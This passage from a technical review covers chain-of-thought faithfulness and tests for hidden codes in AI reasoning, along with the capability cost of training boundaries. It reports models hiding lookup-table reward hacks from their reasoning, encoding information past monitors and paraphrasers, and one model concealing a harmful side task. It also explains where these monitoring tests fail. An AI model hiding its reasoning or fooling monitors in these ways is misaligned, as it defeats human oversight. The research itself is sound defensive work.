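Companies that hide the raw chain of thought from users may already have part of this overhead. If they pass the reasoning to a separate model that summarizes it, as one commenter suspected, they could have a separate model write the reply as well. That seems plausible for chat but would be harder for agents, where the text after the reasoning is often a command that a weak Face could get wrong.

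The same idea can be combined with MONA. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post *OpenAI: Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* proposed that an agent reason privately before each step about how to win approval, then present the step to a judge. MONA would remove the incentive for tricks that span several steps, and a monitor reading the private reasoning could catch tricks within a single step. Conditioning is a problem here too, because the judge's approval would train the private reasoning along with the presented step. The developer couldn't simply remove approval from the reasoning's update, because approval would often be the only training signal for good reasoning.

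### Three measures of information flow

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, keep a single model and alter its training updates. They are trying to prevent bypass. Here x is the prompt, z the chain of thought and y the answer. Information should travel from x to z to y, without a shortcut from x to y. Jia and colleagues ask for three properties:

- *Sufficiency* means that the reasoning settles the answer, so H(y | z), the uncertainty that remains about y once z is known, is low.
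- *Completeness* means that the prompt adds almost nothing once the reasoning is known, so I(x; y | z) ≈ 0.
- *Necessity* means that the answer depends causally on the reasoning, so changing z would change y.

Vague reasoning is insufficient. Reasoning is incomplete if it doesn't mention a hint in the prompt that the model followed. A justification written after the model has settled on its answer can look sufficient but still be unnecessary.

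To measure sufficiency, the researchers give the reasoning to a separate reference model and calculate how uncertain that model is about the answer. For the other two, they use gradients. Let g_t be the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to token t, which estimates how strongly a small change to that token would affect the answer. Then

prompt share = Σ_{t in x} g_t / Σ_t g_t

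reasoning share = Σ_{t in z} g_t / Σ_t g_t

A low prompt share indicates completeness and a high reasoning share indicates necessity. The two measures overlap more than the definitions do, because the two shares and the share for the answer's own tokens add up to one. When one falls the other usually rises, so agreement between them is little extra evidence.

Jia and colleagues tested the measures on two models, using difficult science questions where adding a hint had changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures. An alternative measure of necessity, based on how far the answer distribution moves when the model can't attend to its reasoning, put the two models in the wrong order. The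 corresponding measure of completeness became unreliable when a model was nearly certain of its answer, as trained models often are. The test compared only two models, but it showed that some natural measures can mislead.

### Four changes to the training update

During training, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and the training program reinforces those that score above the group's average. Jia and colleagues change only the calculation that turns a scored response into new weights, and keep the sampling and rewards the same.

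The *update mask* stops the answer from attending to the prompt during that calculation. In a transformer, an attention logit s_ij determines how much position i draws on position j. The mask sets

s_ij ← −∞ for every answer position i and prompt position j

which reduces the attention to zero. The model has to account for its answer without looking directly at the question. However, it did look at the question when it wrote the response, so the update no longer matches the computation that produced the text.

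The *gradient mask* avoids this mismatch. Let G_ij be 1 when i is in the answer and j is in the prompt, and 0 otherwise. The method replaces the logit with

sg(G_ij s_ij) + (1 − G_ij) s_ij

where sg is a stop-gradient. The value is the same as before, so the model still reads the prompt while answering, but training can't directly strengthen that connection. Unlike a stop-gradient across sampled text, this one has an effect, because the error signal flows backward through attention.

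The *chain-of-thought gradient* works on positions instead of connections. For a layer with inputs X, weights W and bias b, it calculates

Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b

where m is 1 at the reasoning's positions and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The output is numerically the same as usual, but only the computation at the reasoning's positions can change W. An error in the answer still affects the weights if it can be traced back through attention to the reasoning.

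*FACT*, short for faithfulness-adversarial CoT training, makes the prompt less dependable. It finds a small disturbance that would raise the training loss L,

δ = ε · sign(∇_δ L), with the gradient taken at δ = 0

and adds it to the model's internal representation of the prompt before calculating the update. The constant ε sets the size of the disturbance. A model that relies on its reasoning should suffer less from the disturbance than one that copies from the prompt.

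The two masks block direct attention from the answer to the prompt, but they don't make the answer depend on the words of the reasoning. While a model writes a chain of thought, its activations at each word also carry information from the prompt. The model can use those activations when it writes the answer, so a fact from the prompt can reach the answer without appearing in the reasoning text. A separate Face can't do this, because it receives the Mind's words and not its activations. It can still bypass the reasoning if it is given the prompt.

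Kokotajlo wanted Mind and Face to keep some of the training pressure away from the reasoning, whereas the chain-of-thought gradient concentrates the pressure there. If a developer combined this method with a penalty on the output, spillover would probably get worse. Jia and colleagues didn't encounter this problem because they rewarded the model only for correct answers and for passing tests.

### Hints, lookup tables and ordinary mathematics

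In the first experiment, Gemma 3 1B solved multiplication and division problems that came with a professor's guess. The guess was right 75% of the time, so copying it would give about 75% accuracy. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. All four methods made the model mention them substantially more often. With most of the methods, accuracy still levelled off near 75%, but the chain-of-thought gradient also made the model much more accurate when the guess was wrong.

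The researchers counted a mention whenever the reasoning contained the guessed number, so a correct calculation that arrived at a correct guess would also have counted. A second test is more convincing. They altered the number either in the prompt or in the reasoning, by flipping its sign, doubling it or replacing it at random, and measured how far the answer distribution moved. They summarized the results as

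(K_z − K_x) / (K_z + K_x)

where K_z is the shift caused by altering the reasoning and K_x the shift caused by altering the prompt. Under ordinary training the score became more and more negative, meaning that the prompt mattered more. With the two masks and the chain-of-thought gradient, it stayed near or above zero. FACT helped less consistently. A score of zero still means that the prompt affects the answer as much as the reasoning does, so the shortcut had narrowed without closing.

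The second experiment gave Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters a faulty program and a set of visible tests. The reward depended only on those tests, and the models learned to cheat with a lookup table that returned the expected result for each test input. Nearly all the repaired programs passed the visible tests under every method. For the smaller model, the pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%.

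After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never revealed the lookup table. It described edge cases and stated that a corrected version would follow, but the answer contained the cheating program. The gradient mask failed the same way at both sizes. With the other three methods, the lookup table usually appeared in the reasoning before the answer, most consistently with the chain-of-thought gradient. A language model judge found the same pattern.

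Jia and colleagues don't explain why the gradient mask failed. It may have failed because it leaves the shortcut fully usable and only stops training from directly strengthening one connection. The model could already copy test cases from the prompt into a program, so a stronger connection may not have been necessary. The update mask removes that connection during the update, so training then favors putting the test cases in the reasoning.

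The successful methods made the cheating visible but did not reduce it. In the published examples, the reasoning contains a draft of the lookup table but doesn't describe this as cheating. A monitor that reads code would still catch it before the program ran. But a developer who wants genuine repairs would also need better tests or a different reward.

For the third experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without hints on DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, then tested it with wrong hints. They compared only ordinary training and the chain-of-thought gradient. They left out the masks, which don't work with fast attention software and need a full attention table whose size grows with the square of the text's length. Prompts and responses could total 11,024 tokens, compared with 1,024 in the arithmetic experiment, so the table would be about 116 times larger.

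The two models were equally accurate on problems without hints throughout training, so the method didn't measurably reduce ordinary performance. They also followed wrong hints about equally often. When they did, the ordinarily trained model's reasoning reflected the hint less and less often as training went on, while the reasoning of the model trained with the chain-of-thought gradient reflected it at least implicitly in about 90% of cases by the end. This is the best evidence for the method, since the model can't have learned to mention hints from training on them. However, both models were small by commercial standards, and a wrong number in a prompt is easier to spot than most reasons a model might have for concealing something.

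### A private code can pass all three tests

The loan pipeline shows why good scores on these measures don't rule out a code. The deciding model saw only the summary, so completeness was perfect, because the application could add nothing once the summary was known. The summary was also necessary, because the decision had nothing else to depend on. Yet the summary conveyed nationality in a way that a person would have missed. The measures track whether information passes through the text, and encoded information does.

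Sufficiency offers some protection because it uses a separate reference model. In the two-phrasing example, suppose the reference model has the reader's original habits, accepting 60% of the time after A and 50% after B. Its average uncertainty about a fully trained pair's decisions would still be 0.985 bits out of a possible 1, so an arbitrary code would score poorly on sufficiency.

That protection is easy to lose. A chain of thought often states its answer near the end, which leaves the reference model with little uncertainty about the answer, however strange the earlier text was. Natural codes are a problem even when the text doesn't state the answer. A gloomy loan summary would shift the predictions of a reference model that has learned English much as it shifted the original reader's, and the model's increased confidence would count in the summary's favour.

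Jia and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn forms of obfuscation that their evaluations don't cover. Their experiments gave the models little reason to obfuscate, because the models could write anything in their reasoning, including a lookup table, without penalty. Since closing a bypass increases the pressure to encode reasoning, developers who use these methods should be especially careful not to penalize the model's reasoning.

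## Testing whether the text carries hidden information

A text can pass measures of information flow and still carry a code, so a developer who uses a training boundary also needs to test for hidden information. A sensible order is to audit the training run, change one attribute of the input, paraphrase the text, give it to a reader trained elsewhere, and then ask people to predict the answer from it.

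### Auditing the training run

The audit starts by comparing saved weights from before and after training, which should match exactly for any module the design called for freezing. The developer then lists every score used in an update, which module it updated, and what text each grader could see. The developer also needs to know how the team chose training examples and checkpoints, because selecting them by outcome doesn't show up in the reward code.

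Records may describe the intended design rather than the one that ran. If the design is meant to keep outcome reward from the writer, one can check this directly by processing the same batch twice, changing only the outcome rewards. The writer's update should be identical both times.

If outcome reward reached the writer, the boundary failed, but the writer may not have learned a code. Claude Mythos Preview's graders had accidentally seen some of its reasoning, yet the paraphrase test in Anthropic's April 2026 system card found no sign of encoding. If an audit finds that no outcome reward reached the writer, this run is unlikely to have taught it a code. The audit can't rule out leaks the writer already had before the run, like those of the frozen digit classifier.

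### Changing one attribute of the input

Next, the developer changes an attribute that should not affect the decision, as Farquhar and colleagues did with nationality, and keeps the rest of the input the same. If the decision changes and the text gives no adequate reason, the attribute has a hidden effect. That effect might bypass the text, though. To check whether it does, the developer can replace the original text with the text written for the altered case and keep the reader's other inputs the same.

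Random sampling can produce false alarms. If changing the nationality changes 9% of decisions, but running the same application twice changes 8%, the developer has little evidence that nationality affects the decision. Unrealistic inputs are another problem, because an applicant whose nationality no longer fits the rest of the form may get a different decision for that reason alone.

A negative result applies only to the attribute tested, and it can't rule out effects below a certain rate. If no decision changes in 300 independent pairs, the true rate of changes could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

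For a chain of thought, the developer can add a hint to the question and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Anthropic did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, using both correct and incorrect hints, and found that the models did not always mention using them. When a model doesn't mention a hint, it has usually left the hint out of the text rather than encoded it there, so this version of the test is better at finding bypasses than codes.

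### Paraphrasing and the figure of 3 bits per kilobyte

The developer then has another model paraphrase the text and measures how much worse the reader does, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the autoencoders' descriptions.

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) estimated how much hidden information could survive paraphrasing. It first showed that a code could improve a model's performance. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched a user's political views 80% of the time when trained to encode an intermediate result in its choice of opening sentence, compared with 54% when it answered directly. A version trained to choose its opening sentence at random did no better than answering directly.

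Models of the time were unlikely to develop elaborate codes on their own, so the researchers built six hiding schemes as stand-ins for what a future model might learn. In each scheme, a model answered a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo then paraphrased the answer, and a decoder designed for the scheme tried to recover the string. In most experiments the stronger GPT-4 wrote the answers, because a developer would need a paraphraser too weak to read the code and pass it on.

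The researchers measured how often the decoder recovered the whole string. If the string has n bits and the decoder gets it exactly right with frequency f, and the message is otherwise completely scrambled, the capacity in bits per answer is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)]

For example, recovering a 30-bit string in 8% of answers counts as about 2 bits per answer. The formula leaves out partial recovery, so it somewhat underestimates the true capacity.

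Paraphrasing almost always brought the capacity below 2 bits per answer. It worked best when the paraphraser also saw the question and was told to keep only what was relevant to it. According to a companion post with the same title, answers were around 750 bytes long, so 2 bits per answer is 2.7 bits per kilobyte, or about 3. That figure comes from the most successful of six schemes, on two sets of questions, with answers of a particular length. For the answers in the study that averaged 1,310 bytes, 2 bits per answer would be only 1.5 bits per kilobyte.

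Roger and Greenblatt thought their estimate might be too high, because their schemes could use shared secrets and long computations that a model couldn't carry out while writing. It might also be too low, because long reinforcement learning could find irregularities of language that people don't know about, or because future writers might be much further ahead of their paraphrasers than GPT-4 was of GPT-3.5. Both of those models are now several generations old, so the estimate is mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

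The acceptable capacity depends on what someone could do with it. The companion post calculates that at 2 bits per kilobyte, a model that reads at most 100 kilobytes at once receives no more than 200 hidden bits, too few to explain a complicated software exploit. But a loan decision takes only one bit, so even a short summary at 3 bits per kilobyte could carry it.

### Later measurements on Claude models

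*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (Roger, 2025) looked for codes that might have developed during real training. Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct mathematical chains of thought from an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the originals had contained a useful code, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse, but the two were almost equally accurate. Copies trained on empty reasoning, or on counting from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly, so the content of the reasoning mattered.

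Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Mythos Preview with 9,000 mathematical transcripts, using Claude Sonnet 4 as the paraphraser. Performance was again very similar with the original and paraphrased reasoning. *Section 4b*, a summary of the system card, reports accuracy of about 86% for both and 16% for empty reasoning. The transcripts came from an earlier checkpoint, but one taken after most of the reinforcement learning, and Anthropic expects that any encoding would have emerged gradually.

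This is good evidence against a hidden code that helps the model do mathematics. It is weaker evidence about other work, because the transcripts involved no tools and gave the model little reason to conceal anything. The test also can't detect omissions, since paraphrasing can't recover what the model left out. When Anthropic instructed the same model to complete a harmful side task unnoticed, it succeeded about 4% to 5% of the time, more than any earlier Claude model. When it had plenty of room to reason, it kept the side task out of its text.

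### When a paraphrase loses precision

A fall in performance is harder to interpret, because the paraphrase may have removed ordinary information. In the loan example, the applicant's income exceeded expenses by only $355. A paraphraser that rounded both figures to the nearest thousand would remove that margin, which should decide the case, and the reader would do worse even though the text contained no hidden information. Roger and Greenblatt found that paraphrasing lowered the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 8% on general instructions when the answers contained no hidden message.

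An unfamiliar style can also lower accuracy. In an exploratory experiment, Roger asked a model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, and its accuracy on mathematics dropped by 7% before any paraphrasing. This is one reason to retrain a model on paraphrases, as Roger did, instead of replacing its reasoning while it works. Retraining has a similar problem, since an unusual style may be harder for a base model to learn.

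The developer can control for these effects by also paraphrasing text from a version of the writer that predates the training in question. Suppose paraphrasing lowers accuracy from 80% to 75% with the old writer's text and from 90% to 78% with the new writer's. The drop is 7 points larger for the new writer. This may be only because the new writer uses more exact figures, so the developer should next check that every number and named fact survived the paraphrase. The developer can also give the original and the paraphrase to an outside reader. If only the trained reader does worse with the paraphrase, a private code becomes much more likely.

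When performance doesn't fall, the paraphraser may have preserved the code. A faithful paraphrase of a gloomy loan summary, for example, will still be gloomy. Roger and Greenblatt note that a weak paraphraser may also be unable to replace the writer's example with a different one, and the choice of example can carry information. Paraphrasing may also destroy only part of a code's usefulness. If it destroys only a fifth, a 1-point fall in performance could reflect a code worth 5 points.

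The result is especially doubtful if the same paraphraser was used in training, because the writer may have learned an encoding that survives its paraphrasing. Schulz suggests deploying with a paraphraser as different as possible from the one used in training, and the same precaution makes sense for testing.

### Diagnostics for pathological reasoning

If the model doesn't need a text, paraphrasing it reveals little. Liu and colleagues therefore also test the model with its chain of thought removed and with it replaced by reasoning about an unrelated task. After each change, they calculate the probability the model assigns to its original answer.

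Let L₀ be the negative logarithm of that probability with the original reasoning, so a higher value means a less expected answer. Let L_none, L_para and L_other be the corresponding values after the three changes. The metrics are

necessity = (L_none − L₀) / (L_none + L₀)

paraphrasability = (L₀ − L_para) / (L₀ + L_para)

substantivity = (L_other − L₀) / (L_other + L₀)

All three lie between −1 and 1, and higher values are healthier. The pattern across them should indicate what is wrong.

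| Type of reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near zero | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalized | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |
| Post-hoc | Near zero | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

To test the metrics, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, to have each problem deliberately. They used three puzzles, which involved rearranging binary strings, calculating dates and finding the largest island in a grid. Another model had solved fewer than 20% of these without a chain of thought and more than 90% with one. For each puzzle, the researchers trained on 5,000 examples:

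- For encoded reasoning, they replaced numbers and task words according to a fixed codebook.
- For internalized reasoning, they paired each question with a chain of thought from a different puzzle.
- For post-hoc reasoning, they put the correct answer in the prompt.

The researchers trained a fourth model on ordinary reasoning for comparison. They measured separation by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. In general, each metric detected the intended problem. Necessity distinguished the post-hoc models from the healthy ones, paraphrasability distinguished the encoded models, and substantivity distinguished the internalized models.

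The paraphrasability signal was strongest early in training and then weakened, most visibly on the island puzzle, so a developer who tested only the finished model might have missed the code. Some substantivity scores for the encoded models also differed from the prediction. The encoded and internalized models were hard to train without losing accuracy, which may explain part of this. A difference between averages doesn't show how often a developer would misdiagnose a single model.

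These test models were probably easier to diagnose than a real case, because they learned by imitation and the encoded models had the full codebook in their prompts. A code that developed under reward would not come with a codebook. The paraphrasability formula can also exaggerate small effects when a model is confident. A fall in the answer's probability from 99% to 95% scores −0.67, nearly as bad as the −0.74 for a fall from 90% to 50%, so developers should also check the raw probabilities.

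The necessity test needs care in other settings because a model may reason inside its answer, as Schulz warned. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent this. When they began the answer for the model and limited it to a few words, the apparent benefit of a chain of thought for the most accurate of their 36 models rose from 2.7 points to 16.0. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the probability of a fixed answer.

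*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) offers a way to choose better test questions. It proves that on "maximally serial" tasks, roughly those where each step must wait for the previous one, a transformer's accuracy depends entirely on the content of its chain of thought, however developers trained it. On such a task, a model can't pass a paraphrase test merely by ignoring its text, though the content could still be encoded.

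### Giving the text to another reader

The developer can also keep the text fixed and change the reader. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of steganography on this comparison between readers. A message counts as steganographic if it helps its intended reader more than it helps a comparable reader who doesn't have the code. Older definitions are based on whether a message differs statistically from innocent text, so applying them requires a sample of reasoning already known to be innocent.

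Let X be what both readers already know, Z the text and Y the correct response to some auditing task. U is the best average score that a reader can achieve. The information in Z that the intended reader R can use is the improvement it brings:

I_R = U_R(Y | X, Z) − U_R(Y | X)

I_S is the corresponding quantity for the outside reader S. The steganographic gap is I_R − I_S, and dividing it by I_R gives the normalized gap, 1 − I_S/I_R. When I_R and the gap are both positive, the normalized gap is the share of the text's usefulness that the outside reader can't access.

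In the earlier two-phrasing example, both readers score 0.50 without the text. After joint training, the trained reader scores 1.00 with the text, and an outside reader with the original habits scores 0.55. So I_R is 0.50, I_S is 0.05, and the normalized gap is 0.90.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models trained to use codewords while tracking a coin. A model trained with four codewords gained 0.52 in accuracy from its own reasoning. A model trained with two of them gained 0.37 from the same text, so the normalized gap was 0.29. The gap was 0.92 for an outside reader trained on none of the codewords, and about zero when the two models were identical.

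A positive gap suggests that the text contains private information. Unlike a drop in performance after paraphrasing, it can't come from a rewrite that destroyed useful detail. But differences in ability between the readers can distort the gap. When the researchers used a weaker outside reader, the gap was sometimes negative, because the weaker model benefited more from plain reasoning. An outside reader that is bad at using long texts would make the gap too large. Outside readers from the same model family as the trained reader can make it too small. In one experiment with ciphered reasoning from a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, outside readers based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5. These distortions are another reason to choose outside readers from other families, with about the same ability as the trained reader.

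The auditing task matters just as much. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the words of some mathematical reasoning but left its numbers intact. The gap was near zero when readers had to solve the problem but large when they had to tell whether the text mentioned being under evaluation. A model that deliberately underperforms on the auditing task could also hide the gap.

A gap of zero doesn't rule out hidden information either. In the loan task, Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to signal nationality through the tone of its loan summaries. With the summary, the trained model and the base model both predicted the loan decision correctly 88% of the time, and the summary improved the base model's predictions more. By this definition the summaries are not steganographic, because any capable model can interpret their tone. A bank would still want to know that its decisions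 followed nationality, and it could find this out only by changing the nationality. Asking the models to name the nationality didn't work, because the summary didn't help either model do so.

### Asking people to predict the answer

Models trained on similar text may share habits that people lack, so the last test uses human readers. They see the text without the original input or the system's answer, predict the answer and explain their prediction. The developer should first remove any sentence that states the conclusion. People can also predict accurately from very little information, as they did with random passages from film reviews, so the test needs a comparison group that sees uninformative text.

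People can replace the outside reader in the gap formula. In the picture game with human-written captions, the normalized gap was −0.11 when training could change only how the writer chose captions, and 0.17 when it could also change both agents' image networks. People may do badly on a specialized text because it is difficult, so a change in the gap is more informative than a single value. But a test would need nearly 900 judgements for each version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in human accuracy from 92% to 88%.

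People who correctly predict a decision from a summary may be relying on its tone rather than its facts. For example, a person reading a gloomy loan summary would probably predict a refusal, and be right. To test for this, the developer can give a second group only the facts from the summary, in a standard order and without commentary. If people who see the full summary predict the decision better, the summary's tone or emphasis is carrying information that the facts don't.

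## What the boundaries cost in capability

A training boundary can pass all these tests and still lower performance too much for a developer to accept. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows how. Its system, MMOA-RAG, uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it answers questions from documents it finds. A rewriter turns the question into searches, a fixed search engine fetches ten documents, a selector chooses among them, and a generator writes the answer. One question is what name a Vermont soccer team's conference used from 1988 to 1996.

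After separate training, the rewriter searched only for the team's current conference. None of the ten documents contained the answer, but the selector kept eight of them and the generator wrongly answered "Yankee Conference". After joint training, the rewriter added a second search for the conference's name in those years, the selector kept the one document that contained that name, and the generator answered correctly.

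The separately trained rewriter had learned from example rewrites, which couldn't teach it what worked with this search engine and generator. Its training also didn't score the final answer, so it was never rewarded for a correct one. The later modules couldn't make up for the missing document, so errors accumulated. If each of three modules succeeds 90% of the time and can't repair earlier mistakes, the whole system succeeds only 73% of the time.

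Useful detail may also lack an agreed label. Nobody had labeled which documents help the generator, so to train the selector separately, the researchers counted a document as useful if it shared any significant word with the question or its answer.

Not every boundary imposes all these costs. If the developer freezes only one module, the other can still adapt to it.

### Three kinds of cost

A boundary may lower the measured reward, which is the score that training or a benchmark records. It may lower true task quality, meaning how well the system does what the developer wants. It may also require extra compute. Researchers often report measured reward as though it were task quality. To keep the two apart, one can write the measured reward as

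R = Q + E

where Q is what the system earns by doing the task as intended and E is what it earns in ways the developer doesn't want. A boundary then changes the reward by ΔR = ΔQ + ΔE, and a benchmark usually shows only ΔR.

In the loan pipeline, the reward lost under MONA was all E, because the system could earn it only by using nationality. The lower reward was therefore the intended result. When the model wrote its own tests, MONA lowered the measured reward but raised true quality. But losing a strategy like Move 37 would reduce Q.

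### The same retrieval modules, trained together and apart

Chen and colleagues built MMOA-RAG's three trainable modules from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained each module on examples of its own task, then trained all three together. The reward for joint training was the final answer's F1 score, which measures how much its words overlap with those of a reference answer. Joint training raised F1 from 44.7 to 48.3 on HotpotQA and from 43.0 to 46.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, two datasets whose questions require several facts. On AmbigQA, where one fact is usually enough, F1 rose from 46.7 to 48.6.

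These gains probably overstate how much capability a boundary would sacrifice. The joint system had all the separate training plus a round of reinforcement learning, so it used more compute, and the extra amount grows in proportion to the number of modules. The separately trained selector had only crude word-matching labels to learn from, and F1 was both the reinforcement learning reward and the test metric. MMOA-RAG's lead over the best rival method also shrank from 1.8–2.7 points to 0.3–1.4 when it used search engines it hadn't trained with.

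The researchers tried leaving each module out of the joint training in turn, and performance was best when all three were trained. Leaving out the selector reduced performance least, apparently because the generator learned to ignore irrelevant documents. On AmbigQA, leaving out the generator reduced it most. The loss in capability from a boundary therefore seems to depend heavily on which module it protects. But all three modules share one set of weights, so a module left out of the training could still change along with the others, and these results can't show exactly how much freezing it would reduce performance.

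Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, offer a cleaner comparison. They built four pipelines from two small retrievers and two generators, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and trained each pipeline in several ways:

- In independent training, the retriever learns from labelled pairs of questions and relevant documents, while the generator learns to answer from documents that the original retriever finds.
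- In joint training, the retriever earns credit for documents that improve the generator's prediction of the answer.
- In two-phase training, the generator learns while the retriever stays frozen, and then the retriever learns while the generator stays frozen.

The table gives averages over the four pipelines. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer.

| Training | HotPotQA exact match | HotPotQA hours | PopQA exact match | PopQA hours |
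|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 0 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Independent | 29.3 | 27.4 | 40.6 | 3.2 |
| Joint | 29.5 | 49.3 | 41.6 | 8.0 |
| Two-phase | 30.0 | 61.0 | 41.0 | 9.4 |

Independent training came within a point of joint training on both datasets and took about half the time or less. Its retriever found relevant documents less often on HotPotQA (21.4% recall, compared with 24.3% for joint training), but this hardly affected the answers. The saving in compute depends on having labelled documents, which cost money to produce.

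This is good evidence that a boundary can reduce capability very little, but only for a retriever, which chooses among existing documents. A module that writes its own text can benefit more from adapting to its reader, and has more ways to develop a code. The researchers also reused the learning rates they had tuned for two-phase training in the joint runs, which may have made joint training perform slightly worse.

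### A trained searcher and a frozen answerer

*s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained only the module that searches. The searcher, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, earns reward when its documents let a frozen generator answer a question that the generator got wrong after an ordinary search. The paper compares it with Search-R1, an earlier system that trains one model to both search and answer, with exact match as the reward.

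The researchers preferred a measure they call generation accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer or if a judge model marks it correct. The alternative, exact match, gives no credit for a full sentence naming Barack Obama when the reference is just his name. In their own check, generation accuracy agreed with human judgement on 96.4% of samples, and exact match on only 15.8%. The table shows averages over six sets of general questions. The untrained answerer is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

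| System | Exact match | Generation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, trained to search and answer | 43.6% | 52.7% |
| Search-R1's documents, untrained answerer | 17.3% | 54.0% |
| s3's documents, untrained answerer | 17.7% | 56.1% |

The top two rows use documents from the same trained searcher, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of training the answerer. Training raised exact match by 26 points but did not improve generation accuracy, because the answerer had mostly learned to phrase its answers as exact match requires. A developer who looked only at exact match would have concluded that freezing the answerer greatly reduced capability. Generation accuracy may somewhat overstate the untrained answerer's performance, since a longer answer has more chances to contain the right name.

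The systems didn't use equal compute either, but here the one with the boundary used less. Training s3 took 114 minutes on five GPUs, compared with 3,780 minutes for Search-R1. The 114 minutes don't include filtering about 170,000 questions to find those the generator couldn't already answer. s3's searcher still learns from outcomes, so this boundary has the weaknesses of any frozen reader.

### Planners and executors

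In agents, the writer is often a planner and the reader an executor that carries out the plan. *JADE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with MMOA-RAG, is the strongest published case against boundaries. Its planner decides how to break up a question, and its executors rewrite searches, select documents and write answers. All of them run on one Qwen2.5-7B model. Joint training reached an average F1 of 53.9 over seven question sets, while a similar system that trained only the planner reached 41.2. The researchers attribute the gap to executors that can't carry out sophisticated plans.

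Most of the 12.6-point gap seems to come from weak executors rather than from the boundary itself. The frozen executors had no training for their roles or for giving the short answers that score well on F1. With GPT-4o, a much more capable model, as the frozen executor, the average on two of the question sets was 56.8, compared with 58.2 for the jointly trained executors and 41.1 for the untrained small ones. A fairer test would train the executors on their own tasks before freezing them. MMOA-RAG's modules had that kind of training, and joint training then added only two to four points.

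In *Planner Matters!* (2026), Wu, Zhu and colleagues found that a boundary can improve performance. They split a web-browsing agent into a planner, which writes a plan and the next subgoal, and an actor, which chooses what to click or type. A larger model judged each finished episode and supplied the reward. Training the planner with a frozen actor gave success rates of 68.3% on Amazon tasks and 28.9% on a recipe site, compared with 48.8% and 13.3% when both were trained. Joint training did better on Coursera (42.9% compared with 38.1%), and the two methods tied on Google Maps. The percentages imply only 40 to 45 tasks per site, so one task changes a success rate by more than two percentage points.

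The joint version used the same weights for planning and acting, and the researchers think the two roles interfered with each other. They suggest that separate weights might solve this but would roughly double the cost of training. The result is therefore stronger evidence against sharing weights than against joint training. Splitting a system can also affect capability in itself, whether or not its parts are then trained separately. Before any training, splitting a 7-billion-parameter model into a planner and an actor raised success on the four sites from 12.3% to 40.6%, though it required more model calls at each step.

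### Subagents that write reports

In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied research agents in which a main agent assigns searches to subagents and reads the reports they write. They compared four versions of a 124-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find facts. A judge model also rated the reports as helpful, neutral or harmful.

| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
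|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Then outcome reward for the main agent, subagents frozen | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| Then outcome reward for both | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| Then outcome reward for both, filtered by a judge | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% |

Freezing the subagents lowered the score by only 0.6 points compared with ordinary joint training, and neither version matched the model they started from. These differences are small enough that chance may explain some of them. The fall in helpful reports under joint training is more informative. When every subagent shares the team's reward, training reinforces a misleading report if the main agent succeeds anyway and discourages a good one if the main agent fails.

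The filter in the last row corrects for this. A judge rates each report without seeing the main agent's final answer. Helpful reports can then get credit for a success but no penalty for a failure, while harmful reports can get a penalty for a failure but no credit for a success. The filter is not a training boundary, because neutral reports are still scored on the outcome alone, but its results suggest that judging the text on its merits can improve performance. However, the judge had the correct answer to each question, which a developer won't always have, and the same rubric was used for both the training and the ratings in the table.

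Other results favour joint training. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the main agent and the subagent separate models. Training both consistently beat freezing the subagent on three benchmarks. The subagent's reward combined the correctness of the final answer with a judge's rating of the subagent's own work.

Developers can also train the modules alternately. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) describes training an executor to follow a frozen planner, then freezing the executor and training the planner. With one round of this, neither module trains with a changing partner, although each can still learn the other's habits. *PilotRL* (2025) reports a temporary drop in a planner's reward during training and tentatively attributes it to the planner adjusting to its executor. Joint training adds this kind of adjustment, which is also how a private code could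 start.

### Cascades in speech translation

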